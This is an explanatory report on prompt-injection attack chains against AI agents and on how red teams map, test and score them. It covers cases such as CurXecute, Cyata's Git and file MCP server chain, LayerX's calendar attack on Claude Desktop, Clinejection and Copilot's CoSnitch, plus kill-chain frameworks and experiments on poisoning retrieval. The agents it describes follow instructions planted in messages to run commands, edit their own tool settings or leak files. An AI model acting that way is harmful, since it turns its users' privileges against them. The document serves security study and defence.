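Agents commonly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The maker of a tool writes an MCP server, a program that lists the functions it offers and describes each one and its inputs. The application passes this list to the model. When the model chooses a function and fills in the inputs, the server performs the action and returns the result, which goes into the context window. Despite the name, many MCP servers are small programs that run on the user's own computer with her permissions.

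One server may bring in text from strangers while another can write files or run commands, and the model determines what passes between them. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* points out that an attacker who can influence the context window can therefore influence both which function is called and its inputs.

CurXecute, an attack on the code editor Cursor, used MCP both to deliver a malicious message and to run the attacker's command. According to SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say*, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, had Cursor read a Slack message through an MCP server. The message made the agent add an entry to the file in which Cursor lists its MCP servers. The entry included a command to start the new server, and Cursor ran it without asking. Unlike in the Copilot attack, the attacker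 didn't need to turn off approvals first.

GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) explains that Cursor's agent needed approval to edit existing sensitive files such as this one but not to create new ones, so a project without the file was exposed. According to Aim Labs, as relayed by SecurityWeek, the fault was instead that suggested edits reached the disk and Cursor acted on them before the user could accept or reject them. Abu (2025), who reported the flaw for Aim Labs, gives its severity as 8.6 and writes that Cursor acknowledged and fixed it.

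### Anthropic's Git server and a file server

The fault in CurXecute lay within one product, but Cyata, a firm that sells controls for AI agents, found a chain that needed two MCP servers, both from Anthropic. Anthropic maintains an official MCP server that lets a model use Git, the program most developers use to record successive versions of a project. A folder that Git manages is called a repository.

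Cyata's researcher found the first flaws by reading the server's code. A user could restrict the server to one repository, but the server did not check that the path the model supplied with each request matched it. The function for creating a repository also accepted any folder. An injected instruction could therefore make the model turn the folder holding a user's login keys into a repository and ask Git to show its contents. The keys would then be in the context window, but the Git server itself provided no way to send them out.

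Cyata reported this on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports. A day later the report's status was "informative", HackerOne's label for reports that need no immediate action. The team then looked for a flaw with a more direct effect and found that the function for comparing versions passed one of its inputs directly to Git's command line. An attacker could write that input as a command-line option that made Git overwrite a file of their choice with the comparison, which was usually empty.

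To run a program, Cyata needed to write files with chosen contents. Anthropic's file server for MCP can do this, as can many AI code editors. Cyata first tried to plant a hook, a script that Git runs at certain moments. This failed because the operating system runs a hook only if the file is marked executable, and neither the file server nor the editors set that mark. Cyata then used filters, which are commands named in a repository's configuration that process each file as the user adds it to the next commit. Git passes these commands to the shell, so no file has to be marked executable.

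The finished attack creates a repository in a folder the model can write to. It uses the file server to add a script and a configuration whose filter runs that script. It then has the Git server add a file, and Git runs the script as configured. The attack does not use the flaw in the comparison function.

| Component | What it allowed | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Creating a repository in any folder | 6.5, Medium | 8.8, High |
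| CVE-2025-68145 | Working outside the permitted repository | 6.4, Medium | 9.1, Critical |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Overwriting files through a command-line option | 6.3, Medium | 7.1, High |
| File server | Writing files, as intended | Not a flaw | Not a flaw |
| Git server with file server | Running the attacker's program | No score from Cyata | No score from Cyata |

Techzine comments that the flaws would have interested attackers much less individually. The severity scores only partly support this. GitHub, which assigned the three CVEs, rated them all Medium under CVSS 4.0, but NVD rated them High or Critical under version 3.1, according to Intruder's listing. Version 4.0 scores damage to the faulty component separately from damage to other systems. In records such as MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), GitHub entered all the damage under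 other systems, presumably because the files at risk lie outside the Git server.

NVD also marked CVE-2025-68145 as needing no user interaction but marked the other two as requiring it. The reason is unclear, since an injected instruction has to reach the model in the same way in all three cases. Changing the rating for CVE-2025-68145 to Required would lower its score from 9.1 to 8.1. Neither score accounts for the file server, which is meant to write files.

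Anthropic reopened the report on 24 July, after Cyata reported that it had achieved code execution, and accepted it on 10 September. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), Anthropic then removed the function that created repositories in version 2025.9.25. This closed the attack route that Cyata later published. The CVEs appeared only on 17 December, so for nearly three months users had no public notice that the September update mattered for security.

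### Claude's desktop extensions

In Cyata's chain, the Git server was flawed but the file server was not. In February 2026 the browser security firm LayerX described an attack in which no single component is clearly flawed. It involves Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, and its extensions, which are MCP servers that a user installs with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. Unlike browser extensions, they run without a sandbox and can read files, run commands and use stored credentials.

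LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which Claude had access to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. A calendar event contained visible, undisguised instructions to download a software project and run its build file. The user asked Claude to check her latest events and "take care of it", and Claude downloaded the project and ran it. LayerX calls the attack reliable but does not give the number of trials.

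LayerX describes this as a zero-click attack. The user never opens the event, but her request does involve it, because she tells Claude to act on whatever the calendar contains. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have understood her to mean scheduling conflicts. Most probably would, though it would be odd for an assistant to ignore an entry that reads like a task after such a request. The case is less like EchoLeak than like Comet, where the user asked the agent to accept the attacker's invitation.

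LayerX assigned the score of 10.0 itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Under CVSS 3.0, one of the two versions LayerX used, a flaw can reach 10.0 only if it needs no user interaction. If user interaction is rated Required, the highest possible score is 9.6, which is still Critical. The choice of rating therefore affects the headline more than the priority of a repair.

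Anthropic declined to make any changes. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. It reasoned that users choose which MCP servers to run and what those servers may do. A spokesperson added that the victim must have deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. LayerX stresses in its report that no confirmation appeared. Both statements can be true, since a user tired of approving calendar lookups may have turned off the prompts weeks earlier without considering what an invitation could later make Desktop Commander do.

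In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Roy Paz of LayerX said he had also tried Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, and that they asked permission before going beyond the user's instructions. His colleague Eyal Arazi said a compromised browser agent gives no access to the computer's files. Three weeks later, Zenity Labs published an attack on Comet that reached the user's files. The difference between Anthropic's product and the others was therefore smaller than LayerX claimed, although Comet's agent did not run programs.

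### Cline: what the researcher showed

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers began using Claude to sort the bug reports, called issues, that people file on its GitHub page. Each new issue started a workflow, an automated job on GitHub's servers, in which Claude read the issue and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and no user had to be present when the workflow ran, so an attack by this route is zero-click in the strictest sense.

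Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how to get from there to Cline's users. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package contained a script that runs automatically during installation, before the model could inspect it. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic account. It worked every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

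At this point the attacker had gained little. The sorting job could read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and the only secret it could access was a key for using Claude. The valuable credentials belonged to another workflow, which published a test version of Cline every night.

The two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files so that jobs don't have to download the same components each time. A job cannot overwrite a cache entry, but since November 2025 GitHub had been deleting the least recently used entries as soon as their total size exceeded 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then store his own under the same names. The nightly job would load the attacker's files at about two in the morning, and they could run his code and steal the publishing credentials.

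Cline had separate credentials for nightly and full releases, but this gave no protection. Two of the three marketplaces that distribute Cline tie credentials to the publisher, so the nightly credential could also publish full releases. The third, npm, ties credentials to a package, and Cline used the same package for both. Each of these arrangements is convenient, and none would have given an outsider access without the sorting agent.

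Khan demonstrated the injection but did not poison Cline's cache or take its credentials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces his statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's repository. His account of the later steps relied on GitHub's rules and on a tool he had already written and used to poison caches elsewhere. He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, wrote three more times without a substantive answer, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of publication.

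### Cline: what the attacker did

Someone else had already used the idea before Khan disclosed it. Bargury (2026) reconstructed the events in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, using an AI tool and a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, twelve days before the disclosure, an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation filed an issue with a very similar title. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". Khan's test copy had been public, so the attacker could have read the wording there.

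Bargury recovered the issue but not the script it fetched, so what happened next is less certain. Khan had noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, like those his own cache tool leaves behind. These failures and the later use of a stolen credential make it likely that the attacker followed Khan's entire route.

Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February. Rizwan (2026), writing for the company in *Post-mortem*, explains that somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page that Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens. On 10 February Khan heard from an anonymous correspondent who said he had working credentials, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced everything.

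On 17 February the attacker used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added instruction to also install OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. That is roughly normal for eight hours, based on the figure of about 90,000 weekly downloads in the AI Incident Database. The number of people affected is unknown because some of the downloads were probably automated builds.

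Reports differ on how much harm this did. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells monitoring for such attacks, calls OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it can run commands and keeps a service active in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because the installation did not start that service. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the attacker's instruction fetched the latest version. Plate's judgement fits the facts better. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

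Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. The same account had probed an automation project that the software company New Relic had set up for public testing. The incident still counts as an attack in the wild because Cline had not agreed to the intrusion and users had not agreed to the installation. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after the disclosure. That is correct for the publication on npm, but if Bargury's timeline is right, the public disclosure could not have caused the break-in.

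The Copilot chains stopped working once Microsoft had closed a step. Cline closed two steps, the sorting agent and the shared cache, but was still attacked a week later because the attacker already had the credentials the chain yielded. Repairing a chain that yields credentials has to include revoking them.

Later in 2026 researchers found another route into a Cline agent. A companion program called Kanban ran a small server on the developer's machine and did not check which website was contacting it. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*, any page the developer visited could send prompts to a running agent and execute code. A conventional web flaw delivered the prompt, so the attacker did not have to wait for the agent to read malicious content.

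### Who owns a flaw between two components

Rehberger found that Copilot could edit its own settings, and Microsoft, which owned both the agent and the editor, fixed the problem. It is harder to decide who is responsible for a flaw that arises only when a calendar from Google, an application from Anthropic and a command runner from another developer are combined.

Anthropic holds that the user combined the components and is responsible for the result, as she would be after installing any other program. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, defended a version of this view to CSO Online. He said that vendors cannot fix the chaining of actions, because agents exist to do it, and that firms should control which extensions their staff install. The argument has some merit, since a user who installs a command runner and turns off its prompts has chosen to let the assistant run commands.

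But she has not asked for one that runs a stranger's commands, and she has no practical way to foresee which pairs of tools would allow it. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions, which form 1,225 possible pairs, and each update can change what a pair can do. Cline's maintainers, who build coding agents for a living, gave shell access to an agent that read messages from the public, so ordinary users can hardly be expected to judge such combinations better.

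The makers of the individual tools cannot easily prevent this either. Like the payment service in the invoice example, Desktop Commander cannot distinguish a command that originated with the user from one that originated in an invitation. Only the application that connects the tools handles both the calendar's text and the resulting command. It could require confirmation whenever outside text precedes a command, or confine the command runner to a sandbox. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber told CSO Online that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, which undercuts the defence that agents simply work this way.

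Paz calls for a model of "shared responsibility" that would state who secures which layer. Steven Eric Fisher, formerly of Walmart's security staff, doubts that any vendor can do this well until the industry agrees on a standard for what an agent may access. For now, vendors seem to acknowledge a flaw when a component fails to enforce its own stated limits. Anthropic's Git server was supposed to stay within one repository but did not, and Anthropic eventually fixed it even though the worst outcome required a second server. Anthropic had not said that Claude Desktop would keep calendar text away from a command runner, so it could say that nothing was broken.

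## How red teams build and test a chain

Red teams attack the assembled application because testing its parts separately can miss a chain. LayerX got Claude to run a stranger's program by using Google Calendar and Desktop Commander together, though a team that tested each separately would have found no fault in either. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes red teaming as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems, which goes beyond running safety benchmarks on a model. The paper advises testers to start from what a system can do and where people use it. It says they seldom need to compute gradients to find inputs that fool a model, because simpler attacks usually work. It also warns that language models amplify old security risks as well as adding new ones. In one case study, an outdated component exposed a video-processing application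 to server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed red-teaming exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that the meaning of "red teaming" was unclear. They argued that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Readers learn little from a statement that a red team tested a product unless they also know what the testers attacked, how often they tried and how often they succeeded.

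### Mapping the application

Red teams start by listing every place where outside text can enter the application, every privilege the application holds, and every way data can leave it. These lists match Willison's three conditions. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* gives the questions an attacker would ask at this point, such as which tools the application uses, where its guardrails sit and what kinds of memory it has. In NVIDIA's example, the attacker learns that a RAG application's database holds valuable documents behind access control, then finds that the application also collects comments from a public developer forum. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean that a stranger's text can end up in the same context window as the documents.

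The list of exits is the easiest to leave incomplete, because it must include the services behind the application. A tester who looked only at Copilot's chat window would have missed the background process that visited addresses in saved files.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where text or a request passes from a party with less authority to a component with more, and asks what the component checks at each one. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security described a boundary with no effective check in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the assistant waited for a user's click before it ran one of nine built-in tasks, but never checked that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click and have Claude read the user's mail.

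The more autonomous an application is, the less completely a tester can map its data flow. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) sorts applications by autonomy. At Level 1, the application makes a fixed series of calls, so a tester can list every path in advance. A tester can't do this for an agent that chooses its own next step, so the safe assumption is that any text the agent reads could lead to any tool it can call.

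### From the harm back to the entry

Once the map is drawn, the team picks a specific harm, such as a stranger obtaining a document from the finance folder, and asks what would have to be true just before it happened. It repeats the question for each answer until it reaches something an outsider can do. The result is an attack graph. Working backward saves effort because an attacker can try almost anything with an injected message, but only a few of those attempts lead to a harm worth reporting.

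The team next tests each step alone, bypassing the others. To test an exit, a tester can write the image address himself and check whether the request reaches his server. To test the model, he can put the message directly in the context window instead of waiting for a search to find it. If the full chain later fails, these results help the team find the step responsible.

Models can respond differently to the same text, so a few tries prove little. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

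1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. For 30 failures that is 9.5%, and for 100 it is 3%. The chain in the earlier calculation succeeded against 2.7% of targets, so a team would need 110 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work even once. The same caution applies to perfect scores. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of 74%.

### Kill chains and catalogues

Teams also check their maps against published frameworks. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack so that defenders can look for a way to stop it at each one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for promptware, its term for prompts that behave like malware, and applies it to thirty-six incidents and studies.

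| Stage | What the attacker gains | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | His text is in the context window | A source that the application reads |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | The model does what it would otherwise refuse | Initial access |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt has the model find out which tools and data are available | Initial access, and a jailbreak if the model resists |
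| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one answer | A mailbox, document store or memory that the application will read again |
| Command and control | He can send new instructions | Persistence, and an application that fetches text from the internet |
| Lateral movement | He reaches other agents, applications or users | Shared data, messages or broad permissions |
| Actions on objective | Theft, payments, physical effects or code execution | The application's own permissions and tools |

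Brodt and colleagues write that attackers may skip, merge or reorder stages, and that the scheme is "not a rigid taxonomy". Attackers don't need a jailbreak if they ask for something the model would do anyway, and they can skip reconnaissance if they planned the attack for a known product. The list of stages is more of a checklist than an attack graph, because only command and control strictly depends on the stage before it.

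As a checklist, the scheme helps a team look beyond the first answer. Its authors distinguish instructions in an email or document, which act again only when a search retrieves them, from instructions in the assistant's memory, which affect every later conversation. A tester who closes the chat after one successful theft would miss both. ChatMate fits the scheme less well. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking M365 Copilot Sandbox ChatMate* describes an attacker who escaped the sandbox to gain two-way control of the assistant after a single trigger, without first planting anything in a mailbox or memory.

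NVIDIA published its own kill chain in September 2025, with five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. It also has an "iterate/pivot" loop for agents that the attacker redirects repeatedly. In NVIDIA's recon stage, the attacker studies the system before planting anything, while in the promptware chain the planted prompt does recon after it arrives. NVIDIA also separates planting the text (poison) from the model taking it in (hijack), so a team is less likely to forget that the text must first be retrieved.

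Neither scheme gives the exit route its own stage. Brodt and colleagues count four stages in EchoLeak, and the last, "zero-click exfil.", covers everything that happened after the model followed the attacker's instructions. Their list omits link redaction and the content security policy, which Ravia's team had to get past separately. NVIDIA splits data theft between the hijack stage, where the model encodes the data, and the impact stage, where the data leaves. Microsoft repaired Copilot mainly by closing exit routes, so a team that relied on either scheme alone could overlook the part of the chain that is easiest to fix.

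*The AI Kill Chain*, by the security firm Pillar Security, reduces the attack sequence to four steps because an agent that chains its own tool calls can run through several traditional stages at once. The firm based the steps on attacks it carried out.

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list are catalogues, and ATLAS numbers each technique for attacking AI systems. Cisco's *AI Safety Security Taxonomy* uses these numbers to match attacks across schemes. For example, stealing an application's standing instructions is AML.T0056 in ATLAS and "System Prompt Leakage" in OWASP's list for LLM applications. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, released a separate top ten for agents with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names goal hijack, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned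 memory, insecure communication between agents and misplaced human trust among the entries. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* also lists misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privilege.

The drawback of a top ten list is that readers tend to consider each item separately. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* points out that a hijacked goal can lead to a misused tool and then to failures in other systems, and that people miss this because they trust the agent's confident answer. Straiker sells automated red teaming, but its point is consistent with nearly every case in the preceding sections.

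| Framework | Organised by | Helps a team notice | Can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptware kill chain | Stages of an attack, from the injection onward | Instructions that survive or spread | The exit route, and the attacker's preparation |
| NVIDIA's AI kill chain | The attacker's progress, with a loop | What an outsider can learn, and a defence for each stage | The exit route, split between two stages |
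| MITRE ATLAS | Numbered techniques | Techniques the team had not considered | How one technique makes the next usable |
| OWASP's agentic list | Kinds of risk | Dangers from memory, other agents and users' trust | The order in which the risks lead to one another |

### A worked example

Tern is a fictional mail assistant, and the figures below are invented. It searches the user's mail and files, reads her calendar, creates events and shows images in its answers. A filter screens incoming mail for injections. Tern's content security policy allows images only from the vendor's own addresses. One of those addresses hosts a service that fetches and shrinks pictures for newsletters.

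The red team lists three ways outside text can reach Tern: email, calendar invitations and shared files. Tern has the user's own privileges and can also create events. Data could leave through images, invitations to outside guests, or hyperlinks, but the team sets aside hyperlinks because they need a click. It decides to test whether a stranger with no account could obtain a secret from the user's files. It creates a test mailbox, plants an invented secret in a file and sets up a server to stand in for the attacker's, then works backward from that outcome.

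- A stranger receives the secret if either exit works (OR):
  - by image, if Tern writes the secret into an image address and the resizing service fetches that address (AND);
  - by invitation, if Tern writes the secret into an event and the calendar sends the event to an outside guest (AND).
- For either exit, all of these must happen first (AND):
  - the filter passes the stranger's message;
  - Tern retrieves the message while answering a routine question;
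  - the model follows it and searches for the secret.

The team then tests each step.

| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Send 20 different wordings to the test mailbox | 4 pass |
| Retrieval | Ask 40 routine questions and check the log for the message | Retrieved 12 times |
| Model | Put one wording that passed the filter in the context window, alone, 50 times | Followed 20 times |
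| Image exit | Show a prepared answer with an image address that leads through the resizing service, 10 times | The request arrives 10 times |
| Invitation exit | Have Tern create an event with an outside guest, 10 times | Tern asks the user to confirm every time |

The invitation exit works only if the user approves, so the team joins the other steps. With a wording that passes the filter, the predicted success rate per question is 0.3 × 0.4 × 1, or 12%. The team asks 100 questions, each in a new conversation, and receives the secret 4 times, so relying on the separate tests would have overstated the danger threefold. The team finds most of the explanation in the log. Tern retrieved the message 31 times, about as often as expected, but the model followed it only 4 of those times, compared with 20 out of 50 when the message was alone. In normal use, the message shares the context window with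 other mail, which probably weakens its effect.

If an attack succeeds in 4 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 1.6% to 9.8%. That rate is for a single question, but the message stays in the mailbox and can affect later questions. NVIDIA makes the same point about its forum example, where the attack persists automatically for as long as the poisoned text stays in the database. If each question carried an independent 4% risk, a user who asked 20 would have a 56% chance of losing the secret.

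The team would write this up as one finding:

> An outsider can obtain a user's files by sending her one email, even if she never opens it. The attack runs when she asks Tern a routine question and Tern retrieves the message. She sees an ordinary answer with a broken image. The message remains active until someone deletes it. The attack succeeded in 4 of 100 trials with default settings (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). We tested one wording that passes the mail filter, and a determined attacker would probably find a better one.

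A table after the summary assigns each flaw to someone who can repair it.

| Step | Flaw | Owner | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Passes 4 of 20 wordings | Mail security | Retrain, but do not rely on it |
| Retrieval | Strangers' mail enters the same context window as private files | Search | Process outside mail separately |
| Model | Follows instructions in retrieved mail | Model team | Reduce the rate, and assume that it stays above zero |
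| Image exit | The resizing service fetches any address | Web platform | Stop showing outside images in answers |

Closing the image exit is the first repair, because it reduces this chain's success rate to zero. The finding also records that Tern asked for confirmation before inviting an outside guest. If a later version drops that step, the second exit opens, so the team should repeat the test after each release.

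The severity score depends on how the analyst rates user interaction. For data theft with no other damage, CVSS 3.1 gives 7.5 if the rating is None and 6.5 if it is Required. SearchLeak received both scores. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD, although Microsoft also labelled the flaw critical. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), Microsoft gave the lower score because the attack needs a user's action. A finding should therefore state the ratings behind its score so that readers can see where they disagree.

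### Automated attackers

Writing twenty wordings by hand takes an afternoon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Cato's researchers gave that work to AI agents when they looked for ReLeak. Automated search suits this kind of problem because it is easy to check whether the data arrived, and there are too many possible wordings for a person to try.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a language model it had trained to attack Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for injections that work. It can test a draft injection in a simulator, read how the target agent reasoned and acted, and revise the draft. In OpenAI's example, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to her chief executive when she had asked for an out-of-office reply. The model has an advantage over outside attackers, who would not normally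 see the agent's reasoning.

A large number of successful attacks can be misleading. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most successful new attack hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, while no attack hijacked the other copy on more than 11.

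The researchers attribute the gap to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool learns to tell an agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to use that trick everywhere. Both tools had checks to force variety, but these compared wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers used only forty tasks and chose ones on which simple attacks had already worked, but its direction was the same in three of the four set-ups they tried.

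During training, PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a technique it has not used before. A red team can sort its attacks the same way without training an attacker, and report how many distinct techniques worked. The number of attempts also matters. Standard injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents that PIPETTE had hardened, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them does not measure the effect of persistence exactly, but a low success rate for single tries is weak evidence of how an agent will hold up against an attacker who can revise.

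### CoSnitch: asking the assistant how it works

Varonis found a chain in Copilot Personal largely by talking to Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) calls this method "meta-hacking". The researchers asked Copilot how a prompt might run without the user submitting it. Copilot answered that this was impossible and explained why. They turned each explanation into a natural follow-up question about the structure of URLs or what happens when a page loads with text already in the input field. In one refusal, Copilot described an undocumented URL parameter and listed the protections that had supposedly disabled it.

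The researchers built the address as described, and the prompt ran as soon as the page opened. The test was essential because a model can invent plausible details about its own software, and Copilot's answer was wrong on the most important point, since it stated that the parameter no longer worked. Radware's researchers had also learnt about ChatGPT's tools by questioning it, but those answers described an ordinary function of the product, whereas Copilot's answer revealed a way to attack Copilot.

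The parameter turned an ordinary link into a one-click attack. Once the victim opened the link, the attacker's prompt could make Copilot search any service she had connected to it, such as Gmail or Google Drive, put the results in a web address, and fetch that address, supposedly to summarise the page. In one test, Copilot retrieved the body of an email that contained a password. The attack continued even if the victim closed the tab immediately. The attacker didn't need an image or a forwarding service because Copilot fetched the address.

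Varonis lists a third flaw, which let a web page write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. The instructions remained even after the user changed their password. An attacker can steal mail without this flaw and exploit it without the special link, so it would form a separate branch in an attack graph. The memory flaw is serious on its own. Varonis says the same of each flaw, but Copilot's ability to fetch an address is harmless until an outsider can control what the address contains.

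Microsoft gave the chain a single identifier, CVE-2026-24301, and a score of 8.8, according to TechRadar. Varonis reported the chain in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix on 18 August 2026. The fix took about twice as long as EchoLeak's. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the chain in a real attack. TechRadar speculates that Microsoft simply told Copilot to stop explaining its guardrails. NVIDIA recommends removing such details from an application's output, but that would only make the parameter slower to discover, and anyone who already knew it could still use it unless Microsoft disabled it.

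### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Unlike a company's own red team, which can ask colleagues to fix a chain, an outside researcher has to persuade the vendor that there is something to fix. The cases so far suggest what persuades vendors.

Red teams persuade vendors most effectively by demonstrating harm. Anthropic reopened Cyata's report on its Git server only after Cyata had run a program. Microsoft's severity scale likewise rates an injection by its effect, such as the theft of another user's data. Such a scale offers little basis for rating a report that shows only that a model followed a stranger's sentence and gave an odd answer. Requiring demonstrated harm keeps trivial reports out of the queue, but a researcher who finds one step of a chain then has to build the rest before anyone will act. A team that could have fixed that step early therefore learns of it late.

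The vendor must also accept that the attack crossed a boundary it meant to defend. Anthropic rejected LayerX's report on the grounds that the attack had not done so. User settings can make this harder to judge. Manifold rated its attack on Claude for Chrome as high severity by default and critical when the user has turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which Claude reads the mail silently. A vendor can argue that the user accepted the risk by changing the setting, while the researcher can argue that the vendor offered the setting and the user could not have foreseen a forged click. Reporting the result under both settings at least keeps this dispute from obscuring the default result, which affects everybody.

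There is also a dispute about what a CVE should name. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists a September 2025 post by the team titled "Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models". A practical argument for this position is that engineers can repair an application and say which version contains the repair, whereas a model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions is a matter of degree, and no update is likely to remove it. Microsoft's records are consistent with this position. The CVE for ChatMate names a path traversal in Azure, and the three for ReLeak each cover an exit route.

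Researchers object that the step common to all these attacks then has no identifier and no deadline for repair. The records show each chain as a separate problem that the vendor has solved. After finding its second set of chains in Copilot, Cato's team wrote that as the product gains more ways to act, "that familiar weakness gains more ways out" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). A CVE for the model's behaviour would probably stay open forever, so it would be useless as a record of repairs. It would serve the researchers' purpose better if the vendor published a success rate, measured the same way for each release.

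## Experiments that measure the steps of an attack

The case reports show that chains can work, but they seldom show how often, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. Controlled experiments also count failures, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Most experiments cover only one or two steps, so these rates rarely measure the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

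### Getting retrieved

Many early tests put the hostile text straight into the context window, or had the simulated user ask for the email that contained it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a search would find such text. They took 100 questions from each of eleven public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each question, they planted one hostile document and checked whether it was among the five that the search returned. The search never returned a hostile document that had not been specially prepared.

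Copying the user's question to the top of the document helped, but on one collection it worked only about 20% of the time. A short string of words chosen by a program worked much better. The program generates thousands of random strings, puts each in front of the hostile text, and uses the embedder to measure how close the result is to the question. It then builds the next batch mainly from the words in the best strings, and repeats this up to thirty times. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the embedder, only ordinary paid access, which costs $0.21 to $0.76 per question. On seven of the eleven collections, strings of five to ten tokens got the document retrieved nearly every time. On the two hardest, strings of about fifteen tokens typically got it retrieved more than 80% of the time.

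The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents answered the question. The size of the collection had no visible effect. On the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A firm with many good documents on a subject is therefore somewhat harder to attack through questions on that subject, though far from safe.

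The attacker still has to guess the user's question. Each of these strings targets one question, whereas EchoLeak's email crudely covered many subjects. Rewording the question, however, usually lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points. The attacker also has to know or guess the embedder. Strings built with one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's embedder, while strings built with OpenAI's embedder worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test searches that combine vectors with keywords or re-rank the results with a second model, and many commercial products may do either.

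Other work uses planted documents to make models give false answers. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a passage of at most 100 words that includes key terms from a known question, states the attacker's answer, and explains away the correct one so that the contradiction appears settled. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also uses a single passage per question, which claims that circumstances have changed and that authorities now agree on the new answer. An attacker could use either method without a way to send data out, since the harm is the false answer itself.

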